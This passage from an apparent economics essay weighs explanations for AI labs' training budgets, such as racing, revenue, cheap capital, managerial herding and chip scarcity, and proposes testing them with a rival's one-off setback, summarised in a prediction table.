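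Higher sales can also pay for more training, and SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to use its profit margins to fund new models. But Anthropic's training budget evidently isn't a fixed share of its sales. By Epoch AI's figures, it spent about 91 cents on research compute for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and it spent about $6 billion on research compute, or 37 cents per dollar. At the 2025 rate, it would have spent nearly $15 billion.

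Investors might be providing money too cheaply. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Cheap money makes every project look better, whether or not a rival is building the same thing. A shortage of money doesn't seem to have limited Anthropic in October 2026, when by Mowshowitz's count it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, although it may have been saving for its commitments.

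A shortage of chips could have limited labs' spending. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that Anthropic can't sell its models' work without enough computing power. When chips are scarce, labs may buy everything suppliers can deliver whether or not they are racing, so their budgets would be weak evidence of their motives.

Managers may also have their own reasons to spend. Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, argues that an executive who overspends along with everyone else can blame the industry consensus, while one who holds back and misses a boom looks foolish. Career risk probably matters less to founders who control their companies. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. That control also gives the founders more freedom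 to pursue their ambitions, though a trust can choose most of the board.

### Telling the explanations apart

One test of these models is whether a lab's training budget follows its rivals' announcements after controlling for the lab's own revenue. If revenue alone drove training budgets, including rivals' plans would not improve the prediction. Even if including them does improve it, labs may be reacting to the same news rather than to each other. For example, a breakthrough that makes AI look more valuable may lead every lab to announce a larger budget.

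Buntz reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest about $490–520 billion in 2026, with Amazon's spending rising from roughly $131 billion to $200 billion. The companies publish such plans within weeks of one another, usually after months of preparation, so it's hard to tell from the timing who is following whom.

A setback that affects only one rival would make a better test. Suppose a local power company can't connect a rival's new data center for two years. The delay doesn't change what AI is worth, so if another lab then changes its training budget, the delay is a likely reason. The table shows what each explanation predicts if that other lab's revenue stays the same.

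| Explanation | Effect on the lab's training budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional contest with four equal labs | Small increase |
| Pay-as-you-go patent race | Decrease |
| Customer demand or the lab's own revenue | No change |
| Cheap capital | No change |
| Managers following the industry | Decrease |
| Scarce chips | Increase if the rival's chips become available |

In the $300 billion contest, if the setback forced one of the four labs to cut its budget from $56.25 billion to $40 billion, each of the others would raise its own by about $3.2 billion, which would be easy to miss. The other labs could also spend more because the chips their rival no longer used became available, so economists should look separately at spending on researchers. A lab that had only been short of chips would buy more of them but have less reason to hire.

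A decrease could mean that the labs are racing or that managers are copying one another. Managers worried about their reputations might follow any prominent technology company, whereas a racing lab should respond mainly to rivals for the same customers. The test would also have to account for customers who switch labs because of the setback, which would raise the other labs' revenue.

Most of the data needed to test these models aren't public. Every quarter, labs would have to report spending on training separately from spending on serving customers, along with what they pay for chips and which contracts they can cancel. Budgets from before and after a rival's setback would be even more useful, because actual spending may take a year to change. Even then, five labs over three years would provide only 60 quarterly observations, many affected by the same news.

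Internal records like those Cockburn and Henderson used would help most. The drug companies shared theirs on condition of anonymity, which would be harder to give five AI labs because readers could probably guess which was which.
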